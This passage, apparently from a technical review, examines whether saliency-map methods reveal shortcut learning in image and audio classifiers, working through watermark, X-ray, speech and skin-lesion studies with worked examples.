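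There were earlier warnings of this problem. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing a network's learned weights with random ones and checking whether the heatmap changes. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP heatmaps of a bird still showed its structure after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024) found that popular methods often did no better than edge filters at identifying the features that mattered. The cat and dog experiment is closer to ordinary practice than the test with random weights, because all its networks could perform their task.

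### The same picture with inverted numbers

The watermark brightens its part of the picture and adds edges. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues stored the pictures with 0 for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest, then trained new networks, which performed about as well as before. This changes neither what the pictures show nor the edge filter's score. A pixel of 0.9 among pixels of 0.5 becomes 0.1 among pixels of 0.5, and 2.0 − 0.4 is again 1.6.

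With Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, however, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. Integrated Gradients showed the same drop for the confounded and balanced networks, but no visible change for the networks trained without watermarks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was there.

A model with one pixel is enough to explain the reversal. Let the output be f(x) = wx + b. Now replace x by 1 − x, w by −w, and b by b + w. The new output is

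−w(1 − x) + b + w = wx + b

which is the same as before. For this model, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies the pixel's value by its weight. If w is 1 and x is 0.9, the attribution is 0.9. After the inversion, the weight is −1 and the value is 0.1, so the attribution is −0.1. The model gives the same output for the same picture, but the bright pixel has lost most of its importance.

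The attribution reverses because the default baseline of zero means black in the usual encoding and white in the inverted one, so the comparison changes without the analyst noticing. A bright pixel is very different from black but almost the same as white. If the analyst keeps the baseline black by setting it to 1 in the inverted encoding, the attribution is −1 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.9, the same as before.

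Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues had already shown this with handwritten digits in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017). They subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel the change, so every output stayed the same. Plain gradients gave identical heatmaps for the original and adjusted networks, as did Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. The heatmaps differed for LRP, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero.

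A black baseline doesn't solve every such problem. Kindermans and colleagues added a pattern of checkered boxes to every picture and cancelled it inside the network, so it had no effect on the output. The boxes still appeared in the Integrated Gradients heatmaps for every baseline they tried.

The inverted pictures also pose a problem for the explanation in the 2026 paper's title. A person sees the same watermark in both encodings, so its visual salience is unchanged, but the heat from three of the methods moved in the opposite direction. For those methods, the numbers used to store the colours mattered more than how much the watermark stood out. Clark and colleagues do identify raw intensity as the main influence and count high intensity as a form of salience. Edges are a better explanation for Deconvolution and LRP-αβ.

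### Darker and brighter pictures

A second experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures. The researchers took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded collection, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced collection, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. A third collection had only normal lightness.

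The networks trained on the confounded pictures relied heavily on lightness. Their AUC was 0.968 on similar pictures but only 0.643 on balanced ones. The researchers then compared the importance of the lightness values with the average importance of hue, lightness and saturation.

Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whichever collection the network had trained on. If the heatmaps mainly reflected what the network had learned, those for the confounded networks should have been clearly different, and lightness should have received as much importance in dark pictures as in bright ones, because darkness was just as informative. The difference in importance between dark and bright pictures was somewhat larger for the confounded networks, especially with LRP-αβ.

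Multiplication by the input again explains much of this result. With a weight of 1, a lightness of 0.7 receives an attribution of 0.7 and a lightness of 0.3 receives 0.3. The result is good evidence that these scores are misleading as a measure of what a network has learned about lightness, but it has little to do with eye-catching structures, since the whole picture changed.

Deconvolution did better. It gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the networks trained on confounded data. This is roughly what a useful method should do, although it did not distinguish the networks in the watermark experiment.

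### Suppressor variables

The balanced networks may have had a legitimate use for the watermark. A feature can improve a model's predictions even if it is unrelated to the label, and statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a simple example. The label z is either 1 or −1, and η is random noise. The model receives two features:

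x₁ = z + η

x₂ = η

The first feature is a useful but noisy predictor of the label, and the second alone is useless for predicting it. Subtracting the second from the first gives z exactly, so the best model has weights of 1 and −1.

If z is 1 and η is 0.7, the features are 1.7 and 0.7 and the output is 1. Multiplying each feature by its weight gives attributions of 1.7 and −0.7. The suppressor's substantial score is a fair description of the calculation, because setting x₂ to zero would change the output from 1 to 1.7. Wilming and colleagues prove that many attribution methods assign importance to suppressors in a slightly more general version of the example. They show that the same is true of common tests for heatmaps that erase features and measure the loss in performance.

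A translucent watermark in a photograph might lie across a dog's ear and make it paler. A network could learn to subtract the watermark's brightness and recover the ear. Its output would then depend on the watermark, but this would not be a Clever Hans shortcut, because the network would not be using the watermark to identify the animal. Removing this ability could make the network's predictions worse.

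*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods that credit suppressors cannot answer questions about confounding. This is right if a heatmap is the only evidence. But counting how often the cue appears in each class would expose a suppressor, which would be equally common in all classes. Wilming and colleagues describe a related check that uses the covariance between a feature and the model's output. In the example, the output is z, which doesn't vary with η, so x₂ gets a score of zero.

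However, suppression doesn't explain the main pattern in the cat and dog experiment. If it did, the watermark should have received more importance in the balanced networks than in the networks trained without watermarks, but it received less.

### Did the networks respond to the watermark?

Clark and colleagues treat heat on a watermark as misleading if the watermark was uninformative about the label during training. They take this standard from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which defines importance as a statistical dependency between a feature and the label. But a heatmap is supposed to explain one output of one model, and a feature can change that output even if it was uninformative in training.

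The AUC table suggests that this happened in the networks trained without watermarks. Their AUC fell from 0.898 on unmarked pictures to 0.871 when half of each class had the watermark, and to 0.847 when it was mostly on dogs. If the watermark had pushed their scores towards "dog", their AUC would have been higher when it was mostly on dogs than when it was on half of each class. It was lower, so the watermark probably pushed their scores towards "cat". The networks varied considerably on this test, but the order was the same in the experiment with changing positions (0.897, 0.850 and 0.836).

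These networks therefore seem to have responded to a watermark that was absent from their training data, and some of the heat on it may have been correct. That heat would still mislead anyone who took it as evidence of a shortcut in the data.

The heat on the watermark is harder to justify for the balanced networks. Their AUC was almost the same on balanced and confounded pictures, so the watermark didn't seem to push their scores towards either animal. But the researchers discarded the signs of the attributions, which may have hidden a real difference. If one watermark pixel scores 0.5 and another scores −0.5, their total effect is zero, but without the signs they add up to 1. The watermark should push a confounded network's scores towards "dog", so adding up the signed attributions might have separated it from a balanced network much better than RIW did.

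The team could have checked this without training anything new. It had each test picture with and without the watermark, so it could have measured the edit effect for every picture and compared it with the signed heat on the watermark. This would show whether the heatmaps follow what the networks do. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

### What this changes about the horse photographs

Clark and colleagues are right that heat on the copyright tag could not by itself show that the classifier relied on the tag. The garbage truck watermark that Anders and colleagues found is probably a real example, since it had strong heat but hardly affected accuracy.

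The same doubt applies to a later experiment with the tag. In *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), researchers trained a neural network, VGG16, on the 2007 contest pictures that contain the tags. They made a cautious LRP heatmap, which keeps only a low estimate of each pixel's relevance. It still highlighted the tag on a horse picture, and they took this as confirmation that the network had learned the shortcut. That may well be true, since the network in the original study had trained on a different edition of the pictures. But in the cat and dog experiment, heatmaps highlighted a watermark even for networks that had no reason to use it, so the 2020 claim needs a test with the tag edited out.

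The original case included such tests, both removing and adding the tag. They measured the model's output, so a bias in the heatmaps can't explain the results. Suppression is also an unlikely explanation, because the tag was associated with horse pictures and adding it pushed the answer towards "horse".

The heatmaps are some evidence against a pure salience effect. If the picture alone determined the heatmap, the Fisher vector model and the neural network should have had similar maps for the same photograph, but only the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the neural network with LRP-αβ, using the same weights as the 2026 experiment, where this rule gave the watermark 1.7 to 3.0 times the average importance. The comparison is imperfect because the two horse models also differed in their LRP rules and picture sizes.

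The tag also gets much more heat in the Fisher vector model's map than would be expected from the new experiment. Suppose the tag and the blurred area around it fill 10% of a photograph. At twice the average importance, they would get 20% of the heat, and at three times the average, 30%. Bach and colleagues reported that almost all the heat fell there in the example they chose. A Fisher vector model may respond to lettering more strongly than a small neural network does, but this is far more heat than a modest bias towards bright structures would produce.

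The effect of inverted colours probably doesn't apply to the Fisher vector model. Its descriptors record changes in brightness, so the method never multiplies a pixel's own value by a weight. Sharp lettering could still show up in the heatmap because it produces strong descriptors. Clark and colleagues used LRP with weights of 2 and 1, which they describe as the same parameters that had highlighted the horse tag. But Lapuschkin and colleagues used those weights for the neural network, whose heatmap did not highlight the tag.

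As of October 2026, published replies to the 2026 paper and independent replications are hard to find. The experiment used one basic network design for each task and mostly default settings, so it isn't clear how far the figures apply to larger models or carefully tuned methods. The most useful test for the horse case would be to paste the tag equally often into all 20 classes, retrain the Fisher vector model, and make new heatmaps with the original LRP rule. If the tag still received almost all the heat but adding or removing it no longer changed the model's predictions, the original heatmap would have been correct only by luck.

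## Do the successes extend to cues that are faint or spread out?

The copyright tag, the ruler and the hospital token are easy cues to find. They are small, so each shows up as a single hot spot on a heatmap. The tag and the token also tend to sit in the same part of the picture, so the spot recurs across heatmaps. All three have everyday names, and people can tell without medical training that the token, a metal letter, isn't a sign of disease. Many cues in real datasets lack at least one of these properties, and heatmaps have been much worse at revealing them.

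A cue that covers the whole picture can escape notice even if the attribution method is perfect. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier gives a melanoma score of 10, of which 4 comes from the lesion and 6 from a slight pink tint over the whole photograph. If the heatmap has 100 cells and the lesion fills 4 of them, the tint adds 0.06 to every cell and the lesion adds 1 to each of its own. The map shows 1.06 on the lesion and 0.06 everywhere else, so the classifier appears to rely on the lesion, although the tint supplied 60% of the score. Adding up the cells outside the lesion would give 5.76 and expose the problem, but people usually just look at the colours.

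### Which collection did this X-ray come from?

Zech and colleagues had found that a network could recognise a hospital from most parts of an X-ray, not just the metal token. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, extended this work to four large public collections, three American (NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR) and one Spanish (PadChest). They trained networks to identify which collection an X-ray came from, using 100,000 frontal X-rays from each collection and different patients for training and testing.

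The researchers tried to remove the obvious clues. They gave all the X-rays the same file format, size, average brightness and contrast. They then cropped each image to the lungs and put black squares over the top corners, where markers usually appear. In other versions they kept only the lungs, the heart and nearby vessels, or replaced the X-ray with a map of 14 body parts or a line drawing of their outlines.

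The table gives results for ResNet50, the best of the three network designs. The F1 score combines the share of a collection's X-rays that the network correctly identifies with the share of its guesses of that collection that are right. Random guessing would score about 25 out of 100.

| Version of the X-ray | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Cropped to the lungs, top corners covered | 99.28 |
| Only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels | 98.96 |
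| Map of 14 body parts | 86.59 |
| Outlines of the body parts | 88.62 |
| Cropped, with patches in random order | 97.81 |
| Cropped, with single pixels in random order | 62.52 |

The network could still identify the source even with the markers cropped out. Shuffling patches hardly lowered its score either, so it didn't need the overall layout of the chest. Shuffling single pixels lowered the score far more, and Dack and Dai conclude that the main cues are texture and pixel intensity. But fine texture can't be the whole explanation, because the network still scored 93.67 on cropped pictures only 32 pixels wide.

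If each picture's pixels are shuffled in a different random order, only the picture's mix of light and dark is preserved. These mixes can still differ after the pictures are rescaled to have the same average and spread, and a network could use the difference to tell them apart. For example, four pixels with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 become −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, while 0, 2, 2 and 4 become −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41.

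The heatmaps are the most worrying part of the study. For the cropped pictures, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lungs, even though these networks had never received a disease label. The highlighting could only mean that the lungs looked different from one collection to another, yet a developer who saw the same maps from a pneumonia classifier would find them reassuring.

The study doesn't show that any disease classifier uses an image's source. A classifier would gain from doing so only if the disease were labelled differently across collections or were more common in one of them, as pneumonia was at Mount Sinai. The causes of the difference between collections are also uncertain. The collections differed in patients, machines and file formats. Two came as JPEGs and two as PNGs, and PadChest had already passed through another team's conversion software. Converting everything to one format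 may not erase the traces of earlier processing. The body-part maps suggest that framing or anatomy contributes too. Background filled about 40% of the average CheXpert image and 30% of the average PadChest image.

### Recorded race in medical images

Texture and brightness are at least candidate explanations, but researchers had none for how networks recognised a patient's recorded race. *Reading Race* (2021), an early version of a study that Gichoya and colleagues published in 2022, reports that one chest X-ray network recognised Asian, Black and White patients with scores of 0.93 to 0.94 out of 1. Radiologists generally can't do this from an X-ray.

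The team then made heatmaps for several kinds of image, and all its members looked through them, including those trained in radiology. For breast images, four radiologists on the team examined a random sample from patients with different breast densities. They found no pattern that could explain the predictions.

Race was the label in this experiment, so whatever the networks used to predict it wasn't a shortcut. The same signal could become a shortcut in a disease classifier if disease rates or diagnostic practice differed between racial groups in the training data. In the race experiment, the team knew from the networks' accuracy that there was a signal to find. A team that saw the same vague heatmaps from a disease classifier would have no such clue and would probably conclude that nothing was wrong.

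### Silence in clinical speech recordings

Cues can also be in audio. An earlier study had detected Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy from the silent parts of recordings in one collection of clinical speech. Jouaiti and Ma then examined five other collections. They used software to mark the stretches without speech, joined these together, and trained classifiers on them. They also trained classifiers on the full recordings, and repeated both experiments after running noise-reduction software. No speaker appeared in both the training and test sets.

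They described the sound in three ways, using two standard sets of acoustic measurements and wav2vec 2.0, a neural network for speech. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the three, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Collection and task | Full recording | Non-speech only | Non-speech after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO: dysarthria (impaired control of speech muscles) | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.71–0.74 |
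| DAIC-WOZ: depression | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.60–0.72 |
| NeuroVoz: Parkinson's disease | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.48–0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL: Parkinson's disease | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.54–0.87 |
| UCLASS: place of recording | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.61–0.66 |

Jouaiti and Ma write that classification from silence "frequently matched or exceeded" classification from the full recordings. Without noise reduction, it did so in 8 of 15 comparisons. But 3 of those 8 come from UCLASS, where every speaker stutters, so the task was to identify the recording site. In the four collections with a diagnosis, silence matched or exceeded the full recordings in 5 of 12 comparisons. In MDVR-KCL, classification from silence was little better than guessing, as it should be in a collection without this shortcut.

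The depression figures are also weak evidence, but for a different reason. Only 66 of the 275 participants are labeled "depressed". A classifier that called everyone "not depressed" would have an F1 of 0.86 for the "not depressed" class and 0 for the "depressed" class, for a weighted average of about 0.66. Some of the scores for silence and for full recordings are no better than that.

TORGO's result is the most striking, but the dataset has only 15 speakers. With a fifth of them held back for testing, the score depends on about three people, and a different microphone position for one of them could change it a lot. The drop in score after noise reduction is more persuasive because it appeared with all three descriptions of the sound. It suggests that background noise carried part of the information, as it seems to have done for the recording sites in UCLASS.

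For TORGO, Jouaiti and Ma also computed Shapley values, which average how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to different combinations of the others. Loudness had the highest values. This is more specific than a heatmap because each value belongs to a named measurement instead of a location. They then gave every recording the same average loudness and retrained the classifier. The score for silence was 0.92, compared with 0.90 before, so the classifier didn't need differences in average loudness, although the original one may still have used them.

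As with the black boxes over skin lesions, a classifier trained on silence shows only that the silence is informative. It may be informative for legitimate reasons, because dysarthria affects breathing and a stretch that the software marks as non-speech can contain a breath. Jouaiti and Ma don't claim to have identified the source of the cues, and a heatmap of a recording wouldn't show whether a faint noise came from the patient or the room.

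### Thin and irregular structures

A small cue can still be hard to see on a heatmap if it is thin or has a complicated shape. An older benchmark tested this on ten kinds of finding in chest X-rays from CheXpert. Two radiologists outlined the findings, three others outlined them again as a human baseline, and seven attribution methods produced heatmaps of the same images. Grad-CAM matched the outlines best overall, but its hottest pixel fell inside an outline 29% less often, on average, than the points chosen by the second group of radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

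One of the ten categories, "support devices", is relevant to shortcuts because it includes chest drains, catheters and pacemakers. The networks recognised these devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's hottest pixel lay on a device in only 35.5% of the pictures that had one. Someone relying on such maps could easily have missed that a pneumothorax classifier was detecting drains.

The benchmark also scored how well the whole heated area matched the outline, by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover together. If a drain covers 200 pixels and the heat covers those 200 and 800 more, the score is 200/1,000, or 0.2, even though the heat covers the whole drain. A low score may therefore reflect a coarse map rather than a wrong one. Grad-CAM's average score for support devices was 0.163.

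As with the tumour outlines in the brain-scan study, comparing maps with these outlines tests localization, not faithfulness. The benchmark is good evidence that people shouldn't treat the maps as precise outlines, but it can't measure how often the maps reveal a shortcut.

### Comparing three networks region by region

A pattern too weak to see in one heatmap may show up across a thousand. SpRAy looks for such patterns by grouping similar heatmaps, without knowing what to expect. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, take a different approach with a method called OSCAR. The analyst names a suspect in advance, such as the patient's sex, and needs its value for every picture. OSCAR then compares three networks:

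- the network under test
- a baseline that learned the same task from data in which the suspected attribute was balanced
- a network that learned to predict the attribute itself

For each picture and each network, the software makes a heatmap, divides it into regions and ranks them by their average heat. It then takes each region's median rank over the whole test set. If a diagnostic network relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the network that predicts sex, even after allowing for what both have in common with the baseline. The measure is a *partial correlation*:

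ρ = (r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)]

T is the tested network, A is the attribute network, and B is the baseline. Each r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings.

For example, suppose a network has to recognise blond hair, and the suspected attribute is gender. The regions might have these ranks, with 1 for the most important:

| Region | Tested network | Gender network | Baseline |
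|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Eyes | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mouth | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Chin | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The tested network still ranks hair first, and its correlation with the gender network is only 0.4. Its correlation with the baseline is also 0.4, and the correlation between the gender network and the baseline is −0.6. The partial correlation is (0.4 + 0.24)/√(0.84 × 0.64), or about 0.87. It is high because the tested network and the gender network both rank the mouth and chin above the eyes, unlike the baseline. Four regions are far too few for a real test, but they show what the formula detects.

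Achara and colleagues tried OSCAR on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans. They created the shortcuts by choosing training images in which sex, a naturally occurring cue, was associated with the label. One training set contained 5,000 blond people, only 25 of them men, and 5,000 people with other hair colours, only 25 of them women. They built a similar imbalance between sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) into the X-rays, and between sex and Alzheimer's disease into the brain scans.

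The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans. As the researchers added more of the rare combinations, the correlation fell below zero for faces but only to about zero for X-rays. They take this as a sign that the cues to gender are in particular parts of a face, while the cues to sex in an X-ray are more diffuse, perhaps because breast tissue casts a shadow over much of the image. They acknowledge that this isn't certain, because fluid around the lungs has no fixed position, which could also blur the rankings.

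In the study, a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the inner layers of the skewed X-ray network with an AUC of 0.924. It did almost as well on the balanced baseline, at 0.909, although the baseline was much more accurate for the patients on whom the skewed network performed poorly. Finding that a network encodes sex or race is therefore poor evidence that its diagnoses depend on it.

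Achara and colleagues also used the rankings to weaken the suspect regions inside the network, which is somewhat like a removal test. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the network's accuracy on the combination of label and attribute it handles worst.

| Network and pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, faces | 20.8% | 74.8% |
| InceptionV3, faces | 17.2% | 38.0% |
| ResNet50, X-rays | 25.9% | 30.3% |
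| InceptionV3, X-rays | 34.6% | 33.4% |

The method worked well for faces and hardly at all for X-rays. This would be expected if the X-ray cue is diffuse, because there would be no specific part of the image to suppress. For the X-rays, OSCAR could show that the skewed network resembled the network that predicts sex, but it didn't provide a practical way to remove the cue.

OSCAR can detect a widespread cue only if the cue is stronger in some regions than in others. In the pink tint example, the tint adds 0.06 to every cell, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The method also needs images that are aligned, so that the same region always shows the same part of the body, and any bias in the heatmaps carries over into its results.

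Another weakness is that OSCAR's significance test shuffles the regions as though they were independent. Neighbouring regions of a coarse Grad-CAM map have almost the same heat, so the results probably look more certain than they are. OSCAR can still be useful for checking a suspected cue such as sex or age, but it can't discover a cue that nobody thought to label.

### Generated pictures that change the answer

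If a classifier responds to the colour of the skin, a heatmap can at most highlight the skin. A *counterfactual image* is a version of the picture altered so that the classifier gives a different answer. A person who compares it with the original can see the colour change.

DeGrave, who had led the work on COVID-19 classifiers, later helped audit five skin-lesion classifiers in this way, including two smartphone apps. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues released the preprint as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* and published the final version as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). For each classifier, the researchers trained image generators to turn one photograph into two versions, one that the classifier would call benign and one that it would call malignant. They changed an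 existing technique so that the generator would learn to alter only what affected the classifier's answer. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of pairs, without knowing which picture was which, and wrote down the differences.

The most common difference between the two versions in a pair was a darker lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But the surrounding skin differed too. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted pinker skin in one version in 42% of the pairs. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), DeGrave explains that the pinkness could come from the lighting or the camera's colour balance.

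Because colour is easy to edit, the researchers could test this directly. They shifted the colour of all 20,260 ISIC pictures in their test and measured the change in each classifier's output. Making the pictures pinker moved DeepDerm's output toward benign, lowering it by up to 0.17 on average, and moved the output of Scanoma, one of the phone apps, toward malignant. The directions matched what the dermatologists had seen in the generated pairs. This is one of the best confirmations of any cue in the shortcut literature, and the cue covers the entire picture.

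The edit changed the colour of the lesion as well as the skin. Because a lesion's colour is medically relevant, the test doesn't isolate the effect of the background. The researchers also didn't measure whether pinkness predicted the diagnosis in the training data. They suspect accidental differences in how people took or processed the pictures, but as with surgical ink, the classifiers could respond to pinkness even if it didn't predict the diagnosis in that data.

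DeGrave and colleagues argue that heatmaps would probably have missed most of the attributes they found. They didn't run that comparison in full, but Clark and colleagues' experiment with darkened and brightened photographs supports their claim. Most of the methods in that experiment were misleading about how much networks had learned from lightness.

The audit also found cues that may be relevant to the diagnosis. Brown spots on the surrounding skin can indicate age and sun exposure, and sun exposure raises the risk of melanoma. Hair and skin grooves are clues to where on the body a lesion is. Relying on a copyright tag is a mistake in any horse classifier, but doctors could reasonably disagree about whether a classifier should use brown spots, and attribution methods and generated pictures can't resolve that disagreement.

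DeepDerm is a reconstruction of the 2017 Stanford classifier behind the ruler story. Rulers are not among the ten attributes that stood out most across the five classifiers in the ISIC pictures. This is weak evidence against the story, because few pictures have a ruler and counterfactual images can reveal only changes that the generator is able to make. A generator that has trouble drawing rulers would rarely add one.

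### Drains and catheters in generated X-rays

Han, Žigutytė and colleagues, in *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining*, built the generator and the classifier into one system, DiffChest. It learned from almost 500,000 unlabelled chest X-rays to summarise each one as a list of 512 numbers, z, and to draw an X-ray from such a list. A simple linear classifier, with weights w for each finding, makes the diagnosis from the same numbers. To show what would make a patient's X-ray look diseased to the classifier, the system moves the numbers in the direction of the weights and draws the result:

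z* = z + 0.3w

For example, if z is (1, 2) and w is (2, −1), the new list is (1.6, 1.7). The classifier's score, which is the sum of each number times its weight, rises from 0 to 1.5. With no constant term, the probability of disease rises from 50% to about 82%.

When DiffChest added diseases to healthy X-rays, it sometimes also added drainage tubes, catheters, cables and the wires that surgeons use to close the breastbone. Three radiologists then looked for the suspected cues in real X-rays, 30 for each of three conditions. They found at least one sign of treatment in about 42% of the X-rays with pleural effusion, 82% of those with heart insufficiency and 17% of those with pneumothorax.

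This shows that the drawn objects occur in real X-rays of patients with the disease, which is weaker than Han and colleagues' conclusion that DiffChest can identify confounders in the data. The tables contain no matching count for patients *without* the disease, so they don't show that the tubes are informative. The researchers also don't report erasing tubes from real X-rays to see whether the diagnosis changes. A generator trained on hospital X-rays may add a tube because very sick patients usually have one, even if the tube hardly affects the classifier. The drawings are useful for deciding what to test next.

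### Would anyone notice an unexpected cue?

All these methods rely on a person to recognise the cue, and the evidence that people can do so without a hint is thin. About half of the students in the husky experiment had thought of snow before they saw any explanation. The radiologist who inspected DiffChest's drawings was looking for confounders. The audit of skin-lesion classifiers is a fairer test, because the dermatologists compared pairs of pictures blind and still noticed a pink tint that doctors don't normally use for diagnosis. But they could report only visible changes, and DeGrave and colleagues point out that a change too subtle to see may have a large effect on a classifier. The radiologists who studied the race heatmaps knew that there was a cue and still couldn't find it. Because the cues and the people differed between experiments, we can't tell how much of the dermatologists'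 success came from seeing pairs of pictures instead of heatmaps. A direct comparison would test both kinds of explanation on similar groups of people. They would examine one network with a cue that only the researchers know and a matching network without it, and the researchers would count false alarms as well as discoveries.
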